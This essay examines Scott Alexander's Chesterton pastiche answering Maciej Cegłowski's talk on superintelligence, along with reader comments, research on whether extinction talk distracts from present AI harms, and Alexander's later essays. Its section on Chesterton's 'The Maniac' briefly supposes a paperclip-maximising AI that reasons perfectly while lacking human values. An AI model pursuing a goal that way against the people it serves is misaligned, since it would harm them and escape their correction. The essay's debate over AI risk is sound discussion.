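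### The Church and the atheists

Alexander's Chesterton knows that his opponents will say it isn't enough, and he compares them to the many atheists he has met who complain that the Church spends money on cathedrals and vestments that could have gone to poorhouses. They are unmoved when he tells them about the church kitchens of London and the Christian hospitals in East Africa. He then asks whether they have ever given the poor a shilling, and they tell him that is beside the point.

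The kitchens show that the Church feeds people, but they don't answer the atheists' question, which was whether it would feed more with fewer cathedrals. A better defence would be that people who come to the cathedrals to worship stay to serve soup. The post tries this defence next, saying that St Francis ministered to lepers while the princes of his day did not because "charity is the fruit of humility". It argues that humility needs something great to bow down to, and that it matters little whether that is God, an elephant or a thinking machine.

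This is the most Chestertonian idea in the post. Cegłowski had called the belief a religion as an insult, and the post turns that into a compliment by replying that religion is what sends people to the lepers. The example is weak, though. Many princes of Francis's day were devout, not "undistracted by the burdens of faith", as the post has it. Some of them went on crusade and sacked Constantinople in 1204, so contact with the great and solemn did not make them gentler to the people who lived there.

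Bowing to something is also different from planning to build it. Cegłowski accuses believers of seeing themselves as the few heroes who will save the universe. He jokes that the industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman, and that nobody wants to be Robin. Believing that a machine may soon surpass all of humanity could well make someone feel small, but it might not if he thinks he is the right person to program it. The post discusses only the feeling of smallness.

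Cegłowski also wants more humility. He recommends the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem because English-language science fiction rarely shows humility about what people can do with technology. Near the end of his talk, he marvels that a single force, with laws short enough to fit on an index card, governs everything we see and touch. If any great thing can inspire humility, physics should do so just as well as superintelligence.

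### The infinite and the drains

The post's best reversal is of Cegłowski's closing line about cholera and neglected drains. The post attributes the line to him and doesn't mention John Rich.

The post's first reply is that the doctor who forged the pamphlet went on a medical mission to Haiti during the cholera epidemic there, so it seems odd for a man who has never fought cholera to warn him that his philosophy prevents him from fighting it. The reply is very funny, but it takes a metaphor rather literally. Cholera stands for whatever people neglect while they think about superintelligence, which for Cegłowski was chiefly the misuse of data. The trip does show that one believer didn't neglect actual cholera, since the epidemic began in 2010, three years after Alexander became interested in AI risk.

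The post then reverses its position and argues that if everybody were a plumber and nobody thought about the infinite, cholera would kill us all, "if we do not die of boredom first". The ancients sacrificed to Apollo to avert plague, and the post says we learned to fix drains instead only because Aristotle founded natural philosophy, St Benedict preserved it, Descartes worked out optics and Hooke made microscopes.

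The history here is shaky. The Romans began their great sewer, the Cloaca Maxima, about two centuries before Aristotle was born. In the 1860s, London built the sewers that rid it of cholera, partly because many of those responsible still believed that bad smells caused the disease. But the general point is sound, since nobody could have made vaccines or antibiotics without centuries of research that looked useless at first.

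One commenter, Jtp, complained of the "unwarranted jump" from everyone contemplating to everyone fixing drains. The two sayings are compatible, since it would be a disaster if a whole population did only one or the other. But neither saying helps a person choose between them when some people are already doing each.

To see what would help, suppose that each kind of work has diminishing returns, so that the first plumbers do a great deal of good and later ones do less. If *d* is the share of people who fix drains and *c* the share who contemplate, we might write:

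total good = A√d + B√c, where d + c = 1

The best split is then d/c = (A/B)². If the first few plumbers do three times as much good as the first few philosophers, A/B is 3, and the best split is nine plumbers to every philosopher. If they do equal good, the best split is half and half. The square roots are only an illustration, but almost any curve that flattens out in this way gives a mixture. Cegłowski and Alexander could both accept the formula and disagree only about A and B, whose values depend on the arguments about the machines. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about speculative threats make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

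The post leaves out what would have been Alexander's strongest reply to the argument about drains. Very few people worked on AI risk in 2016, so the next person to join them might have done an unusual amount of good. Alexander had already argued elsewhere for starting early.

### The distraction argument

The post's larger omission is surveillance. Cegłowski mentions malaria once in the talk, in a list, but returns several times to what companies do with data. He describes "Orwellian microphones" going into people's houses, and says that anyone who thinks more data will lead to AI will want to collect as much as possible. He ends by complaining that a powerful system of social control is in the hands of people "distracted by a crazy idea". He was serious about this worry, and his résumé lists Senate testimony on privacy and a talk that compares stored personal data to radioactive waste. Donations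 to malaria charities wouldn't address it, and the post doesn't respond to it.

MIRI replied to the talk in January. It said that attention to one danger from AI will probably draw attention to related ones, and that long-term dangers need a head start because they look harder. It also asked why believing that smarter-than-human machines will someday exist should change anyone's view of how to collect data ethically. That is a fair question about people who only fear such machines, but some of the people who feared them were also building them. Altman had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, and a company that trains AI has good reason to want more data.

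The distraction argument, that concern about AI catastrophe draws attention or money from present harms, has become much more common since. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that disputes it, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". It also quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who, like Cegłowski, thought claims about AI catastrophe sounded closer to religion than research. El Louadi (2025) makes the distraction argument again in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, with surveillance once more as the real danger.

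Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of it. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

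The headlines about extinction worked. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
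| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the changes go the other way. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for results that might look significant by chance. After that correction, only the first figure was clearly significant. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance. It would be real evidence of distraction if it had appeared again, but the larger Study 3 found no such drop. People in every group of that study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

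This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about bias and misinformation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the distraction claim as simply untrue. In a University of Zurich press release (2025), Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. The participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, and they could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. They were also members of the public, whereas Cegłowski was complaining about the people who run technology companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction, counting the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'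 attention.

A person can worry more about everything but can't spend the same dollar twice, so looking at budgets can give a different answer from looking at attitudes. In January 2017 Good Ventures made the $15 million grant for mosquito nets. In March, just before the pastiche appeared, Open Philanthropy, a group that had grown out of GiveWell and advised the same donors, recommended $30 million for OpenAI. The nets were only one of several grants to global health charities that season, and the donors were rich enough to pay for both. But they had promised to give away most of their fortune, and whatever they give to AI over their lifetimes can't also buy nets. If a donor would otherwise have bought a yacht, the AI grant takes nothing from the poor. So the total spent on AI risk doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on what each donor would otherwise have done with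 the money.

Staff time is easier to track. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, founded by effective altruists, used to advise people on a range of problems, including global health. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of very capable AI go well. It kept its older advice online, and other organisations still advise people who want to work on malaria. But its own staff now spend hours on AI that they once spent on other causes, because they came to think AI was more urgent. This is much closer to what Cegłowski predicted than anything in the survey experiments, although whether it was a mistake depends on whether the staff are right about AI.

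## How readers received the post, and what Chesterton himself thought

Most readers who commented on the post in April 2017 discussed how well Alexander had imitated Chesterton's voice, and some asked whether the real Chesterton would have made these arguments. Commenters said little about malaria donations or the orthogonality thesis.

### How the imitation works

Chesterton liked to take something everybody says and turn it round, so Alexander begins by complaining that science fiction isn't as outlandish as its writers think. He says H.G. Wells shocked people by sending an inventor to a distant age, but "the meanest church building in England has done the same" by standing still. Marie, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, was so sure Chesterton had used this example himself that she searched for it, but she didn't find it.

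Chesterton also described ordinary things as if they were miracles. Near the end of the pastiche, centuries of philosophy, prayer and industry lead up to the moment when the heavens open, a choir of angels sings and a plumber fixes a drain. Alexander then says the plumber "plumbs infinite depths". Another reader, Rachael, thought this pun revealed Alexander as the writer, because he also wrote *Unsong*, a novel whose world runs on such coincidences of language.

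The last trick is to turn an opponent's phrase against him. Cegłowski had called superintelligence "the idea that eats smart people", and Alexander's Chesterton complains that Cegłowski doesn't say whether he considers himself digested or just has a low opinion of his own intellect. A commenter called daniel found this unkind and illogical, since an antelope can escape a lion and still be an antelope. Carvenvisage replied that it was a joke and not a refutation, and that Chesterton's writing is full of similar good-humoured jokes.

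That is true, but daniel is right about the logic, and Cegłowski had already answered the question. His story about the UFO in Vermont shows that he considers himself susceptible to such ideas.

### The comments

Most of the 140 comments are praise. Ronh, a "huge GKC fan", opened an account to say that Chesterton would have been delighted. Theodidactus didn't suspect that the piece was an imitation until halfway through. NIP called it the most convincing imitation of Chesterton they had seen, but acknowledged when Alexander asked about others that it was the only one they had seen.

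A few readers disagreed. Hnau said the post didn't quite pass a "Literary Turing Test", and carvenvisage, who had defended the joke, thought it failed completely. Mark made the most useful criticism, that Chesterton's essays usually start from a small story anyone can recognise, such as a talk with a friend or a sign he has seen. In "A Piece of Chalk", for example, Chesterton goes out to draw on the hills of southern England, finds he has no white chalk, and realises that he is sitting on an enormous lump of it. Alexander's post has plenty of paradoxes but hardly any incidents, and the closest it comes to one is the conversation with the atheists.

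Other readers looked for anachronisms, and Alexander replaced a vulgar word after LHN said Chesterton would never have printed it. He kept "two billion pounds", although Witbrock pointed out that a billion in Britain at the time meant a million million, which would make the sum attributed to Lord Gates a thousand times too large.

One commenter, J, posted a passage in which Jorge Luis Borges supposedly describes a Chesterton story about a valley of glass spires with a great mechanical man at its centre. Alexander was fascinated, took the passage as genuine, and asked which Chesterton story it described. Another reader then worked out that J had combined a real Borges passage with invented Chesterton.

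Hardly anyone said the post had changed their mind about AI. Leon thought it was a good argument, but added that "maybe this just shows how taken I am with Chesterton's style". Marie wondered how it would have scored in Alexander's persuasion experiment. Nearly all the recorded reactions come from people who already read the blog, so they are a poor guide to what Cegłowski's admirers thought of the post. At least one reader, 75th, admired both men and wrote, "Mommy, Daddy, don't fight".

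### Would Chesterton have agreed?

Alexander wrote in the comments that he felt a little guilty, since the real Chesterton would probably have been "totally against all of this", though that had also made the post a fun challenge to write. Hlynkacg wasn't so sure, because the passages on fairy tales, humility and rebellious tools resembled things Chesterton really believed. Cecil Harvey suggested that Chesterton would have opposed superintelligent machines without calling them impossible.

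Harvey's distinction matters because a person can think a machine possible and still not want anyone to build it. There is fairly good evidence that Chesterton would have thought it possible. In *Orthodoxy*, his 1908 account of how he came to believe in Christianity, a chapter on what he learned from fairy tales, "The Ethics of Elfland," separates what must be so from what merely happens to be so. If the Ugly Sisters are older than Cinderella, then Cinderella is younger than they are, and no magic can change it. But trees merely happen to bear fruit, and he can easily imagine them growing golden candlesticks instead. So he probably wouldn't have rejected a thinking machine just because it sounded fantastic.

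Unlike Alexander's Chesterton, the real one also doesn't say that fairy tales "inevitably come true". He can imagine a tree growing candlesticks without predicting that it will.

In the same chapter, Chesterton notices that happiness in fairy tales nearly always depends on obeying a prohibition. Cinderella may go to the ball if she is back by midnight, and all the evils fly out when somebody opens a box. Alexander's Chesterton scolds inventors for not having supplied any genies yet, but the real Chesterton read the same stories as warnings about what to leave alone. His reading would have made a better argument for worrying about AI than the one in the post, because it is about danger as well as possibility.

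R Flaum imagined telling Chesterton that our computers keep getting more powerful and that we fear losing control of them, and thought he would answer, "Then stop making more powerful computers." Nancy Lebovitz recalled that when people said you can't put the clock back, Chesterton replied that of course you can, since people made the clock. Another reader linked to a letter that mentions both Samuel Butler and Daedalus, by J.R.R. Tolkien, who was a Catholic, as Chesterton was in his later years. Tolkien agreed that the myth of human flight had come true, and he was horrified: "So we come inevitably from Daedalus and Icarus to the Giant Bomber."

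### Madmen and prophets

Chesterton also wrote things that Cegłowski could have used. "The Maniac", another chapter of *Orthodoxy*, attacks the idea that mad people are illogical. "The madman is the man who has lost everything except his reason," Chesterton writes. If a man believes that everyone is conspiring against him, telling him that they all deny it is no use, because conspirators would deny it too. His theory explains everything, but Chesterton objects that it does so by leaving out most of the world.

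This is close to Cegłowski's story of the robed visitors who have an answer to every question. He also warns about people who "can reach preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning", and the argument from a brain made of ordinary matter to vast amounts of future happiness is a long chain. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, a short post that recommended his talk to new readers in June 2026, ends with that warning.

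A defender could reply that Chesterton's madman lets nothing count against his theory, whereas MIRI, in answering Cegłowski, listed five propositions and said that losing any one of them would weaken the case. The defender could add that "The Maniac" also describes the machine. Chesterton's madman has lost everything except his reason, and a paperclip maximiser never had anything else. Unlike the madman, it need not be deluded, but it can reason perfectly and still lack everything that makes a sane person safe to live with. Chesterton found such a mind easy to imagine, and its possibility is most of what the orthogonality thesis requires.

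The chapter fits the post's argument about genius less well. Chesterton says chess players and mathematicians go mad but poets seldom do, because imagination keeps them sane. He would probably have accepted Newton as an example of mania, but not Samuel Johnson composing verse on his deathbed.

Chesterton's other useful text for a sceptic is *Introductory Remarks on the Art of Prophecy*, the first chapter of his 1904 novel *The Napoleon of Notting Hill*. In it the human race plays a game called "Cheat the Prophet". The players listen respectfully while clever men describe the future, bury them nicely, and then do something else. The prophets take something that is certainly going on and say that it will go on "until it reaches to the sky". One of them, Dr Pellkins, says that when one pig in a litter is larger than the others, we know that it will some day be larger than an elephant. Matthew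 quoted much of this chapter in the comments on Slate Star Codex.

Applied to AI, the pig argument is that people wrongly conclude machines will become gods because computers have become faster and models cleverer. But we know when to stop extending a pig's growth because we have seen adult pigs, and nobody has seen a full-grown machine mind. Bostrom's case, as Cegłowski himself set it out, also includes a reason to expect intelligence to grow beyond the human level, namely that no physical law caps it there. A sceptic may doubt that reason, but has to argue about what limits intelligence and can't just mock the extrapolation.

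Chesterton's own examples have aged unevenly. Another of his prophets, Dr Quilp, imagines a man travelling round the world so fast that he can carry on a conversation in a village by saying one word each time he passes. Chesterton meant this to be ridiculous. Astronauts now circle the Earth about every ninety minutes and talk to people on the ground in full sentences by radio.

The players of "Cheat the Prophet" win by choosing to do something different, not by waiting for the trend to run out. Someone who fears superintelligence could readily accept that, since warnings are usually meant to change what people do.

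### The same disputes, in Alexander's own voice

In December 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued on BuzzFeed that Silicon Valley's billionaires fear a ruthless AI because they are ruthless capitalists, and have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Alexander replied the following month in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that a company chasing profit resembles a machine chasing paper clips, but said the resemblance is no evidence of whether such a machine is possible. He showed how easy such resemblances are to find with a parody, in which physicists believe in black holes because superstars like Einstein suck up all the university funding.

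This repeats the pastiche's argument about Thor and Tesla and adds a warning from Alexander's work as a psychiatrist. He had seen amateur therapists decide that a patient who said her husband hated their children was projecting her own feelings, then learn that the husband was abusing the children. By that standard, his Chesterton was reckless to tell readers that contact with the transcendent was what "Mr. Ceglowski most fears", because he was diagnosing a man he had never examined.

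Some readers thought Alexander had missed the point. Komponisto said that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI as a comparison. Sniffnoy agreed with Alexander but wished he had explained why an AI would be dangerous. Alexander replied that he would answer any argument Chiang made about AI itself.

In 2024, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander criticized the argument that AI will be harmless because people once panicked about something harmless, in this case coffee. algon33 recalls in *the doomers were right* that the AI researcher Yann LeCun also compared fear of AI to fear of coffee. Alexander likened the argument to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. He listed warnings that people should have heeded sooner, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol, and said that a few false alarms prove nothing unless false alarms are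 more common than ignored dangers. In a footnote, he added that the kings who feared coffee houses would breed revolution were right.

Alexander then noticed that his own side did the same thing. Stuart Russell liked to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against overconfidence, but he now saw that it had the same form as the coffee argument. He asked readers to tell him if they caught him arguing this way. His own pastiche does so when it lists fairy tales that came true.

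Some readers who replied on Astral Codex Ten tried to rescue the argument. One proposed that most threats are false when the people who announce them stand to gain from being believed. This is much better than the coffee argument, because you can use it to decide which alarms to distrust. It applies to a company that advertises its product as frighteningly powerful, but it less easily explains researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom another reader offered as the hard cases.

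The argument was still in use the following year. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions Malthus, the Y2K bug, and a prediction by the book's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The reviewer grants that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Yudkowsky's failed forecast is better evidence than the coffee example because it bears on how far to trust his judgement. Y2K is a less clear example, since programmers spent years repairing the fault. But one commenter on Astral Codex Ten had expected serious damage anyway from the many small businesses that did nothing, and still didn't know why so little happened.

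Alexander reviewed the same book in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), where he puts the chance that AI turns on humanity catastrophically at "5 or 15 or 30 percent" and guesses that MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, would say 95 to 99. MIRI would therefore ban research into more capable AI at once, while Alexander would keep the companies honest, study how AI systems form goals, and decide what to do next when the danger is clearer. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a more critical review by Clara Collier, notes that Alexander recommended the book to general readers despite being much less certain of its main premise.

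One of Alexander's reasons for moving gradually is that "AI is coming whether we like it or not". The Chesterton in his pastiche had said much the same about Butler's thinking machines. If R Flaum and Nancy Lebovitz are right about the real Chesterton, he would have objected to that claim more than to anything in MIRI's proposal.

### The colour of the Virgin's coat

Alexander returned to Chesterton himself in April 2025, in an Astral Codex Ten essay called "The Colors Of Her Coat". People were using OpenAI's new image generator to redraw their photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The writer Erik Hoel tried it on a picture of his children and was delighted, but by the third picture he felt "a creeping sadness". He feared a "semantic apocalypse", in which close-enough imitations become so common that the originals stop meaning anything. His children's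 favourite film, *My Neighbor Totoro*, would "just be more Ghibli". He said he feared this more than a superintelligence, at least in the near future, and joked that AI couldn't even beat Pokémon, though a Google model finished one of the Pokémon games that May.

Alexander begins his reply with a line from Chesterton's poem *The Ballad of the White Horse*, in which the colours of the Virgin Mary's coat "were better than good news". Medieval painters made the best blue, ultramarine, from a stone mined in Afghanistan. Alexander couldn't find good production figures, but he got an estimate from the AI model Claude of about thirty kilograms a year for all of medieval Europe. Painters saved it mainly for Mary's coat, so a peasant might see a perfect blue only in church. Then chemists learned to make ultramarine cheaply, and the artist Yves Klein covered whole canvases with it. Alexander admits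 he would frown at a Klein and walk past.

Recordings did the same to opera, and cameras to paintings of Paris, so we have already lived through several of Hoel's apocalypses. (Alexander imagines someone travelling to Italy in 1890 to hear Caruso sing *Pagliacci*. Leoncavallo hadn't finished the opera by then and Caruso was too young to sing it, but the mistake doesn't affect the argument.) Alexander doesn't think this settles the matter, since some of those losses were real. He considers whether having more music makes up for caring less about each piece, and replies that a thousand pleasant one-night stands don't equal one great love affair. He also hopes that abundant art will make room for new kinds of art, but sees no reason why it always should, especially if AI becomes better than every human artist.

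Alexander's answer comes from Chesterton's claim that the thousandth sunset would be as beautiful as the first to someone who paid proper attention. Alexander had taken this for an empty slogan. Then he read Chesterton's biography of William Blake, who said he saw a host of angels when the sun rose, and began to wonder whether Blake and Chesterton were both simply describing what they saw. He thinks this makes neurological sense. The brain combines sensory input with what it already expects, and some people may give more weight to the input. Small children seem to do this, since they will happily hear the same book for the thousandth time. Alexander therefore calls no longer being able to enjoy *Totoro* a "skill issue", gamers' slang for a problem that is the player's fault rather than the game's.

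He limits this advice to individuals. Some people won't have the skill, so he supports Hoel's search for a solution that works for a whole society. He suggests that individuals could use meditation or psilocybin to recover a child's attention, but he doesn't show that the effect of either would last through years of unlimited pictures. His own record isn't encouraging. He visited Jerusalem, where medieval pilgrims went into raptures, and left after three days to look at the architecture in Tel Aviv, which he also disliked.

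He also leaves out Chesterton's belief that wonder goes together with restraint. In "The Ethics of Elfland", where Chesterton imagines God telling the sun to "do it again" every morning, Chesterton also says we should thank God for beer and Burgundy by not drinking too much of them. Oscar Wilde had said that people don't value sunsets because they can't pay for them, and Chesterton replied that we can pay for them by not being Oscar Wilde. By this reasoning, Hoel might have enjoyed his picture more if he had stopped at one.
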